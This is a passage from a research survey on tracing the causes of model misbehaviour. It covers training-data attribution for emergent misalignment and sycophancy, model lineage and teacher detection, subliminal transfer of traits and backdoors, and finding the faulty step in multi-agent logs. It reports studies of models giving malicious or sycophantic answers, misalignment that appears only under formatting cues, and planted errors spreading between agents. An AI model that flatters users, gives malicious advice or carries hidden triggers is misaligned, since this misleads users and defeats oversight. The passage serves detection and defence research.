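Even so, removing the worst fifth of the data lowered the rate by only five percentage points. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than using the full dataset, so the remaining 80% was far more than enough to cause the behaviour. The behaviour was overdetermined, as in the earlier case of five examples that jointly caused dangerous advice.

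The ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the ends. Paulo and colleagues divided the ranked data into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. The most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than random data did, and the least influential group produced one about 20 points lower. The method scores individual examples, but these tests confirm the ranking only for groups of dozens or hundreds of examples.

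Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach bad advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad advice on the original subject, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Overconfident and plainly wrong examples tended to have more influence, but only moderately. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

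The rankings carried over only partly between models. Influence scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. For automotive advice, most correlations between different models were 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two subjects some were negative. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. An investigator who can't access the affected model and uses a similar one instead will therefore get a less reliable ranking.

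### Separating insecure code from secure code

*Follow the Gradient*, published in October by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), returns to the insecure-code dataset. They collected clearly misaligned answers from each of two models already fine-tuned on it, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. They then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. To save time, they used only the last four blocks of the network and left out the correction for curvature.

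The measure of success, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so most of the signal appeared during fine-tuning.

The gradients may partly reflect which texts the fine-tuned models had learned to produce, rather than what caused the harmful answers, because the models had trained on the insecure code examples and not on the secure ones. BehaviorTrace has a similar problem with fluency. Reddy and colleagues did not remove the high-scoring examples and retrain to see if the misalignment went away. Their experiment therefore distinguishes a bad dataset from a good one, but doesn't establish which insecure examples mattered.

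Paulo and colleagues show that a method can be excellent at recognising bad examples without being the best guide to their effects. In a version of their experiment with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

The insecure-code signal also carried over poorly between models in one direction. Reddy and colleagues still got an AUC of 0.832 when they used the Mistral model to analyse Qwen's harmful answers, but only 0.247 when they used the Qwen model to analyse Mistral's. In the second case, the secure example scored higher about three times out of four, so an investigator relying on that result would have blamed the wrong dataset.

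Reddy and colleagues did run a retraining test for a different problem, vulnerability to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They removed the 20% of a 939,343-example dataset that best matched unsafe responses. For a small Qwen model, this cut the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 37%. The filter also helped Llama and OLMo models, even though they had ranked the examples with a smaller Qwen model. They suggest that the link between insecure code and broad misbehaviour is less direct, and so depends more on the model.

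### When a retrained model only looks clean

A filter-and-retrain test can miss misalignment that the questions used to check the retrained model don't trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the model was told to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with only 20%.

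If an investigator replaces a tenth of the insecure code with ordinary conversations, retrains, and asks only the standard questions, the misalignment seems to vanish. Replacing any other tenth would probably have the same effect, so the result is not good evidence that the replaced tenth was the whole cause.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the educational control produced more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on that dataset gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts.

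These cues can mislead an investigator, but they can also help, because the situations that bring out harmful advice sometimes resemble its cause even when the advice itself does not. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest of harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Someone who noticed the difference would have a good reason to look for training data about fish.

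### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

All of these datasets contained something a careful reader could object to. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the data looked harmless. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers, for example by asking if it was sure. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after training on example responses, and 32% of the time after the next stage, preference training.

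In preference training, developers give the model two responses to each prompt and train it to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Blank and colleagues found no sycophantic responses to a user's challenge in the preference data. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved more than one exchange with the user, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs.

The researchers tried to filter out the cause of the sycophancy with a method that compares each preference pair with the change in the model's internal activity during preference training. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A different method selected the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most, but with OLMo's usual training settings they had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

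A filter can fail because the cause is spread throughout the data or because the method missed the examples responsible. Both methods had worked on other datasets, which favours the first explanation, but the best evidence comes from an experiment on how developers had made the pairs.

In about half the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. Blank and colleagues tested both models and found the large one 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the model learned to favour the small model's responses, the rate was 0.6%, well below its level before training. They also trained 15 models with different pairs of response writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained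 76% of the variation in the results.

The cause was therefore the contrast between the two writers, which ran through the whole dataset, so a list of suspicious pairs would not have revealed it. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could have removed over 70% of the data without reducing the sycophancy. Choosing two writers with similar rates would have worked better than filtering.

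*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about when sycophancy arises. It measured several open models throughout training and found that pretraining and training on example responses had already established much of the sycophancy, while preference training often had little or no effect. The two findings may be compatible, because the stage responsible seems to depend on how each developer made the data. Blank and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a large pool of writers, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training. When they replaced that data with responses from their large and small Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

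### Back to the pretraining documents

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to investigate why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject makes it malicious on others. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining data because they believed the important concepts form during pretraining.

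Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, even though its rewards contain much less information than thousands of written examples. This suggests that fine-tuning can strengthen something the model has already learned, without having to teach it malice from scratch.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and identified features that became more active. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or the abuse of power, while others shared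 only a sarcastic or mocking tone.

This is a correlation, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. A document that strongly activates a feature may not have helped create it. A French cookbook would probably activate a model's features for French, but the model would have learned French without it. In this case, the documents may not even have been in the models' training data, which the developers have not published. Vetter and colleagues used a public collection as a substitute.

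A filter-and-retrain test would address the causal question. Researchers would pretrain one model with the villain documents and another without them, fine-tune both on the same bad advice, and compare how misaligned they become. As a control, they would pretrain a third model without an equally large random set of documents. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run this test.

They did run a test that needed less compute, fine-tuning models directly on the documents they had found. When they tidied up the human-written text and paired it with suitable questions, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and many others became incoherent. When they used new questions and answers that an AI model wrote with the same documents as inspiration, the misaligned rate in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, and most answers stayed coherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under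 the same settings. So both the content of the documents and the form or wording of the examples mattered. This experiment tests whether such material can bring out misalignment in a finished model, but it doesn't show whether the documents formed the feature during pretraining.

### What "the source" means here

These experiments give little reason to think that emergent misalignment has a single example as its source. A few hundred examples from a much larger set can be enough to cause it, and many different selections work. The source can still be a set of examples, and this is often the most useful answer for developers because they can remove or replace a dataset. In the sycophancy case, even the right set of examples is not a complete answer. The explanation must also include the fact that one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones.

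A shared feature is a different kind of cause, closer to the middle person in a chain of infection than to the first. Weakening it can stop the misbehaviour, so it passes something like the but-for test. The bad advice acts through the feature, which presumably formed during pretraining. A developer who finds the feature has learned how the model came to misbehave, and perhaps how to suppress the behaviour, but still has to find the data that strengthened it.

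The effect of fine-tuning data also depends on what the model has already learned. Half-insecure code barely affected Qwen2.5-7B and did not misalign Llama 3.1 8B, and the most influential pieces of bad advice differed between models. It is therefore more accurate to say that a dataset caused a particular model's misalignment than to call the dataset the source in general, because the same data might not have misaligned a different model.

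## Tracing a model or a trait back through earlier models

Much of what a model has learned before fine-tuning may come from other models. A developer may fine-tune an existing model, so the new model starts with the old one's weights. Or the developer may train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which researchers call distillation.

Either kind of descent can pass on a flaw. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, prompts designed to attack a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. Models therefore form a real network through which a trait can spread, unlike training examples.

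The network is large and badly documented. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used records of about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and about 3.02 million links between parents and children. A tree has fewer links than nodes, so unless many of these links are duplicates, the network is not a collection of trees. One reason is that developers sometimes merge the weights of several models, so the result has several parents. The links also depend on what developers choose to report, and over 60% of the models on the site have no parent listed, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Licences can mislead too, because they change within a family. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that models in the same family tend to resemble each other,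 but that licences drift from restrictive to permissive as developers build on earlier models.

### Reading descent from the weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct models' family trees from their weights alone. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child model's weights stay close to its parent's. They measure the distance between two models' weights in each layer and average it over the layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links between models.

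Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction to each layer. The correction's rank measures how complex it can be. A child trained at rank 8 differs from its parent by a correction of rank 8 at most, but two such siblings can differ from each other by a correction of rank 16. Horwitz and colleagues therefore measure the distance between LoRA models by the rank of the difference between their weights.

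The distance between models' weights suggests which models are related, but not which came first. Suppose each round of fine-tuning moves the weights by one unit in an unrelated direction. Models have so many weights that unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so two rounds move the weights by about 1.4 units in total. If models A and C are each one unit from B and 1.4 units from each other, B must be in the middle. But the order could be A, B, C or C, B, A, or B could be the parent of both.

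To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w stands for each weight in a layer and μ for their mean. They found that extreme weights become more common during general training, such as pretraining, and less common when a developer specialises the model for a narrower task. Among related specialised models, the one with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the oldest.

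For a larger collection, the method first uses distance to sort the models into families. Within a family, it gives every possible link from parent to child a score equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score in which every model except the root has exactly one parent.

Horwitz and colleagues tested this on sets of 105 image models from five families, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA models of varying rank, 96% for LoRA models of the same rank, and 94% for models with all their weights fine-tuned. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, accuracy was 90% within each family and 83% for the whole set. In a tree of 121 models spanning five generations, it was 79%. The method also recovered all but one of the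 links between five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

When a rumour has spread along a row of people and the investigator knows only how they are connected, the best guess for the source is the person in the middle. With a row of models A, B and C, the kurtosis of their weights can instead point to A, because the weights, like viral genomes, contain some evidence of the order of events.

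This evidence is useful only if the investigator knows what kind of training took place. The Stable Diffusion versions had gone through further general training, so Horwitz and colleagues reversed the kurtosis rule for them. Otherwise, the method would have tended to label parents as children and children as parents, much as swapping the infection rates reversed the conclusion in the two-person example.

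Missing models are another problem. If two siblings are public but their parent is private, the method may label one sibling as the parent of the other, because it must connect every model in a family.

The method also allows each model only one parent. *modelDNA* can estimate the proportion of each parent in a merged model, and in one test it came within 0.011 of the published values. It gives no verdict when the evidence is weak, which is sensible in a dispute over who copied whom.

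### Descent without access to the weights

Companies often let outsiders query a model but not download it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* presents a method for tracing a model's ancestry that needs only the probabilities each model assigns to chosen texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, and models derived from it inherit much of the increase.

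Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Compared with its parent, the final model assigns higher probabilities only to translation texts. Compared with its grandparent, it assigns higher probabilities to both maths and translation texts. It assigns lower probabilities to summaries than a cousin trained on them does. The most likely parent is therefore the model whose probabilities are lower than the child's on one task and similar on the others.

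On 25 trees of seven or nine models, this method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, and 56% when they had only similar texts. Random guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. The method also requires that the investigator know every task used for fine-tuning and that no model be missing from the tree.

Some tests address an easier problem, such as finding a model's family or a set of its possible relatives. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. This method placed models in the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of models that should include all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence, similar to the candidate sets for the source of a rumour.

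### Identifying the teacher

A distilled model does not inherit its teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a weight test that perfectly separated fine-tuned descendants from distilled models in their benchmarks. A negative result on such a test does not rule out a suspected teacher as the source of a flaw, because the flaw can still pass to the student through the teacher's outputs.

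In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on outputs from five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Measuring the similarity between student and teacher texts was almost useless. Looking for common sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition, worked better. A simple classifier using these patterns was right roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. Wadhwa and colleagues concede that the practical value of this accuracy is unclear.

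A student may also find some teachers' texts easy to predict simply because they are simple. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the student. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student,

where both losses are for the teacher's text. Suppose the student's loss is 0.5 on text from teacher A and 0.8 on text from teacher B. A looks like the better match. But if the earlier version's losses were 0.55 and 1.2, the student has improved by only 0.05 on A's text and by 0.4 on B's, so B is the more likely teacher.

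Choosing among four candidates, this method identified the correct teacher for each of the 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained. The student's loss alone, without the earlier version, pointed to the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. It failed on all seven when the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a serious limitation because some companies do not reveal their models' full reasoning.

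It is harder to tell whether the teacher is among the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues accept the top candidate only if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. When they set that margin using other students of the same teachers, they correctly judged whether the true teacher was on the list 83% of the time. For a teacher they had not used to set the margin, they were right only 61% of the time.

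Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers are unknown. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B, which was released two months later. They treat this result as preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. They also don't know which model the method would identify if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

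In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference.

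In one of Nief and colleagues' own experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during fine-tuning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) can pass to a student in the same way as a favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. A student with a different base represents cats by a different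 direction, so imitating the same numbers need not make it favour them. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

A teacher can sometimes pass a preference to a student without a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small Pythia models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in different orders, 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for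 every possible next token, pairs with a shared base had no consistent advantage. Different base models are therefore some evidence against a suspected teacher, but they cannot rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning too.

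Searching the training data for the trait will not find a cause of this kind, and there may be no particular sequence to find. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had similar frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. The trait may also change between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can strengthen a different, related preference in the student, so a search for an earlier model with exactly the same trait could miss the source.

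Records of a model's ancestry are more useful here. If a developer knows which model (the teacher) wrote each dataset and which base model the teacher came from, the developer can test the teacher directly, even if the data looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits passed on through such data from the changes in the weights of the student, the model trained on it, without needing the data itself. But this method also requires the base model, so the investigator must first know the student's ancestry.

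Tang and colleagues also provide something close to a forward model for traits. They used 13 versions of a model, saved at different points in pretraining, as both teachers and students. They could predict the strength of transfer fairly well by multiplying a number for how well the teacher transmits a preference by a number for how well the student acquires one, then correcting for how close together the two versions were in pretraining. If two models share a trait and either could have taught the other, numbers like these could help identify the more likely teacher, as the unequal infection rates did in the two-person example. So far, they cover only simple preferences in small models.

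### Did the behaviour come from the ancestor?

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and an investigator proves that it descends from a base model that also flatters users. The chatbot's own fine-tuning data may still have caused the flattery, and might have done so with any base model. To separate the two explanations, researchers can vary either the base model or the data while keeping the other fixed.

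Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by dataset scored 0.028.

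So the base model mattered more, but even the grouping by base model was loose. The two base models also differ in size and design, so the experiment does not show that their pretraining data was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues did find the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

Other behaviours appear only in the descendants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues that swayed the fine-tuned versions. The internal direction linked to the bias was already partly present in the base models, and fine-tuning made it three to five times stronger. So an ancestor that behaves well may still have passed on a tendency that later training brought out.

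An investigator can rarely afford to pretrain a replacement for a suspected ancestor, but can often fine-tune a different public base model on the same data. If the fault also appears in that model, the data can cause it without the suspected ancestor. If the fault does not appear, the ancestor probably contributed, but the investigator still does not know which part of its training was responsible.

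## Finding the faulty step in the logs of AI agents

Developers often don't disclose which model another was derived from, but teams of AI agents usually produce a chronological log of their messages. An investigator therefore has a history of the failure, not just a snapshot of the result.

Xie and colleagues, whose equation closely fitted the average growth of planted errors, also compared six popular frameworks for building agent teams. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The error spread one agent at a time when the agents formed a chain, but in a star it spread to all the outer agents at once after the hub adopted it.

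How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted at the hub infected 100% of the system, while one planted at an outer agent infected 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An investigator with only a snapshot could treat a widespread error as evidence that it began at the hub. Xie and colleagues suggest using old logs to find where a false claim entered, but their four research questions cover how errors spread, how an attacker could exploit this and how to stop it, not how to recover a hidden origin.

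Researchers use the term failure attribution for trying to identify, from the logs, the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. A log may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, so they need a rule for deciding which one to treat as the cause.

### Which mistake counts

Most benchmarks ask for the "decisive error", but they define it in two ways:

- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow the most common definition, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.
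- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, meaning that every possible continuation fails.

Suppose a user asks a team of three agents for a company's 2025 revenue, and the log reads as follows:

1. The planner misspells the company's name in its instructions.
2. The searcher corrects the spelling but opens the wrong annual report, and passes on a figure labelled "2024".
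3. The writer, whose instructions include checking dates, misses the label and reports the figure as the 2025 revenue.

The planner made the first mistake, but correcting it would not have changed the answer. Correcting the searcher's choice of report would have changed it, so the searcher made the decisive error under the first definition. But the writer could still have noticed the label and asked for the right report. Failure became inevitable only when the writer sent the answer, so the writer made the decisive error under the second definition.

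Chen and colleagues intend this result. In their example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, and they blame the verifier because its job was to catch such errors. The first definition is closer to source detection because it tends to identify where the fatal error entered, whereas the second identifies the last missed chance to stop it. A developer may want to fix both, but scores under the two definitions are not comparable, because naming the searcher would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

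Under the first definition, some failures have no decisive error. If the writer had also confused dollars with euros, correcting either agent alone would still have left a wrong answer. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one log, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and a third agent invented a solution at step 12. The method selected step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have helped without fully solving the problem.

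### From 14% to about 50%

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand. Experts labelled the decisive error in each log.

In tests on the benchmark, language models read the logs in three ways. They read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until they picked a step as the error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Reading the whole log gave the best accuracy for naming the agent, 53.5%, and reading one step at a time gave the best accuracy for naming the step, 14.2%. The agent is easier to guess because a team has only a few agents, while a log may have more than a hundred steps.

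By October 2026, the best step scores on this benchmark were much higher. The table gives results with several models.

| Method | Model | Given the correct answer to the task? | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | No | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 40.5% | 24.6% |
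| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-671B | Yes | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Yes | 47.6% | 24.1% |

With GPT-4o, Liao and colleagues also named the right agent 66.7% of the time for the algorithm-built teams and 74.1% for Magentic-One. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did better than newer models, perhaps because it was their default model and they had fitted their prompts to it. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

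### Tracing an error back through the log

Liao and colleagues start at the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the earlier steps whose output it used, directly or indirectly. A language model then reads those steps in their original order and marks where an agent introduces, passes on, alters or corrects an error. This distinguishes the source of an error from the agents that only passed it on.

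The method also searches for loops, in which agents repeat the same attempt without making progress. Without the loop search, its step accuracy on the algorithm-built teams fell from 50% to 33.3%. Epidemic models have no equivalent of this failure, because agents can get stuck in a loop without any false claim spreading.

Wang and colleagues build a dependency graph, in which the nodes are steps of the log. They draw a link from step p to step q only if all three of these conditions hold:

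- p came before q.
- q would not have happened without p.
- p would plausibly have been enough to bring about q.

A language model judges the last two conditions by reading the log. It then names a suspect and compares it with neighbouring steps in the graph, both earlier and later. For this comparison, a model writes a corrected version of every step. To score step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, asks a model to predict the final answer, and measures that answer's similarity to the right one, S(i). The credit for correcting step i is

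S(i) − S(i − 1).

In the revenue example, suppose the similarity is 0.3 for the original log, still 0.3 with the planner's spelling corrected, and 0.9 with the searcher's report corrected too. The planner gets a credit of 0 and the searcher gets 0.6.

This calculation requires the correct answer, which someone investigating a real failure may not have. It also leaves the later steps unchanged, although real agents would have reacted to the correction. The second condition for a link is a but-for test, which fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause a later one. If two agents give the writer the same false figure, for example, the rule, applied strictly, would link neither of them to the writer's mistake.

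### What each agent had in front of it

A log that records only the agents' outputs can leave out the most important evidence. If it shows only that the searcher returned a 2024 figure, a developer can't tell whether the searcher opened the wrong report or the planner asked for 2024. The Who&When logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures using these logs.

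They therefore collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded how each system was set up and everything each agent received, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. GPT-4o could then look through the record with a few simple tools. The table shows how accuracy fell when they hid parts of the record.

| Record available to GPT-4o | Right agent | Right step |
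| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Early mistakes were hard to find even in complete records. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% when the decisive error was in the last third of the log but 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later work fails.

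Long logs seem to be harder still. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. Five existing methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the faulty step in 2.8% to 13.2% of them. With the same model, these methods scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When, but the tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues reached 24.1% on LongRCA Bench with a method that retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions. The comparison helps to distinguish an agent that made a mistake from one that followed a mistaken instruction.

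### Correcting a step and running it again

The methods described so far use a model to predict what a correction would have done. In replay, the investigator tests this by restoring the run to the suspected step, correcting that step, letting the agents continue, and checking whether the task now succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute has also replayed a real incident, which the next section describes.

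One successful rerun proves little, because agents choose their words partly at random and their tools may return different results. Suppose the revenue team has a 40% chance of success whenever it restarts from the planner's step, whether or not anyone corrects the misspelling. An investigator who corrects it and reruns the task three times has a 78% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.6³), and might wrongly conclude that the misspelling caused the failure.

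As with retraining, the remedy is to compare several runs with the correction and several without it. If nine out of ten succeeded with the correction and four out of ten without it, that would be fairly good evidence that the correction helps. The investigator would need about 400 reruns of each kind to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%.

Randomness also complicates the definitions. In practice, a decisive error under the first definition is a step whose correction makes success much more likely. The second definition is harder to test, because even a hundred failed continuations do not prove that every continuation would fail.

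Chen and colleagues used replay to check up to three suspected steps in each log. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means they found the faulty step in about seven more of the 220 failures. They let the agents run for only three steps after each correction, because longer reruns drifted for unrelated reasons. Their test therefore shows whether a correction removes the immediate mistake, but not whether the agents go on to complete the task.

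Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, avoided this randomness by replaying changes to a database rather than the agents' reasoning. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and success depended on the final state of the database. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the right result. This resembles the inevitability definition, but a computer can check it exactly.

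They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. The share depended heavily on the task and the agent. The same agent had such a step in 36.4% of its failures with airline customers and 2.3% with retail customers, while GPT-4.1 had one in 87.4% of its failures on a newer set of telecom tasks. A method that must always name a decisive step will therefore sometimes name one where none exists.

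Replay can also produce failures with a known cause. To build *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then planted an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers kept only the runs in which the outcome changed from success to failure. This change is much stronger evidence of the cause than an expert's opinion, but some of the runs might have failed by chance after that point even without the planted error.

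### How far people agree

Most other benchmarks rely on people to name the responsible step. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students label their long logs, and at least two students labelled each of 294 logs. Among pairs of labels for the same log, 66.1% agreed on the responsible role and 40.3% on the exact step. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart.

Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the researchers discarded 60 of the 1,200 logs because they were still unclear or inadequately labeled. The final labels are probably better than one student's first attempt. Even so, the best automated score of 24.1% looks less poor given how often two people disagree.

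Agreement is higher on shorter logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a similar scale, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 on the step in customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 in coding runs that averaged about 120.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because a failure may have several causes. According to Naagarajan and Streif, 81% of the 143 logs in another benchmark contain more than one marked error, with an average of four per log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces a benchmark that allows several plausible answers. It concludes that models seemed to struggle at this task in earlier reports largely because the benchmarks assumed a single cause.

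People can also agree because they follow the same convention. When Naagarajan and Streif found no step that made failure inevitable, their rule was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always naming the last step, which requires no reading of the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their sets of runs and beat every method they tested on those sets.

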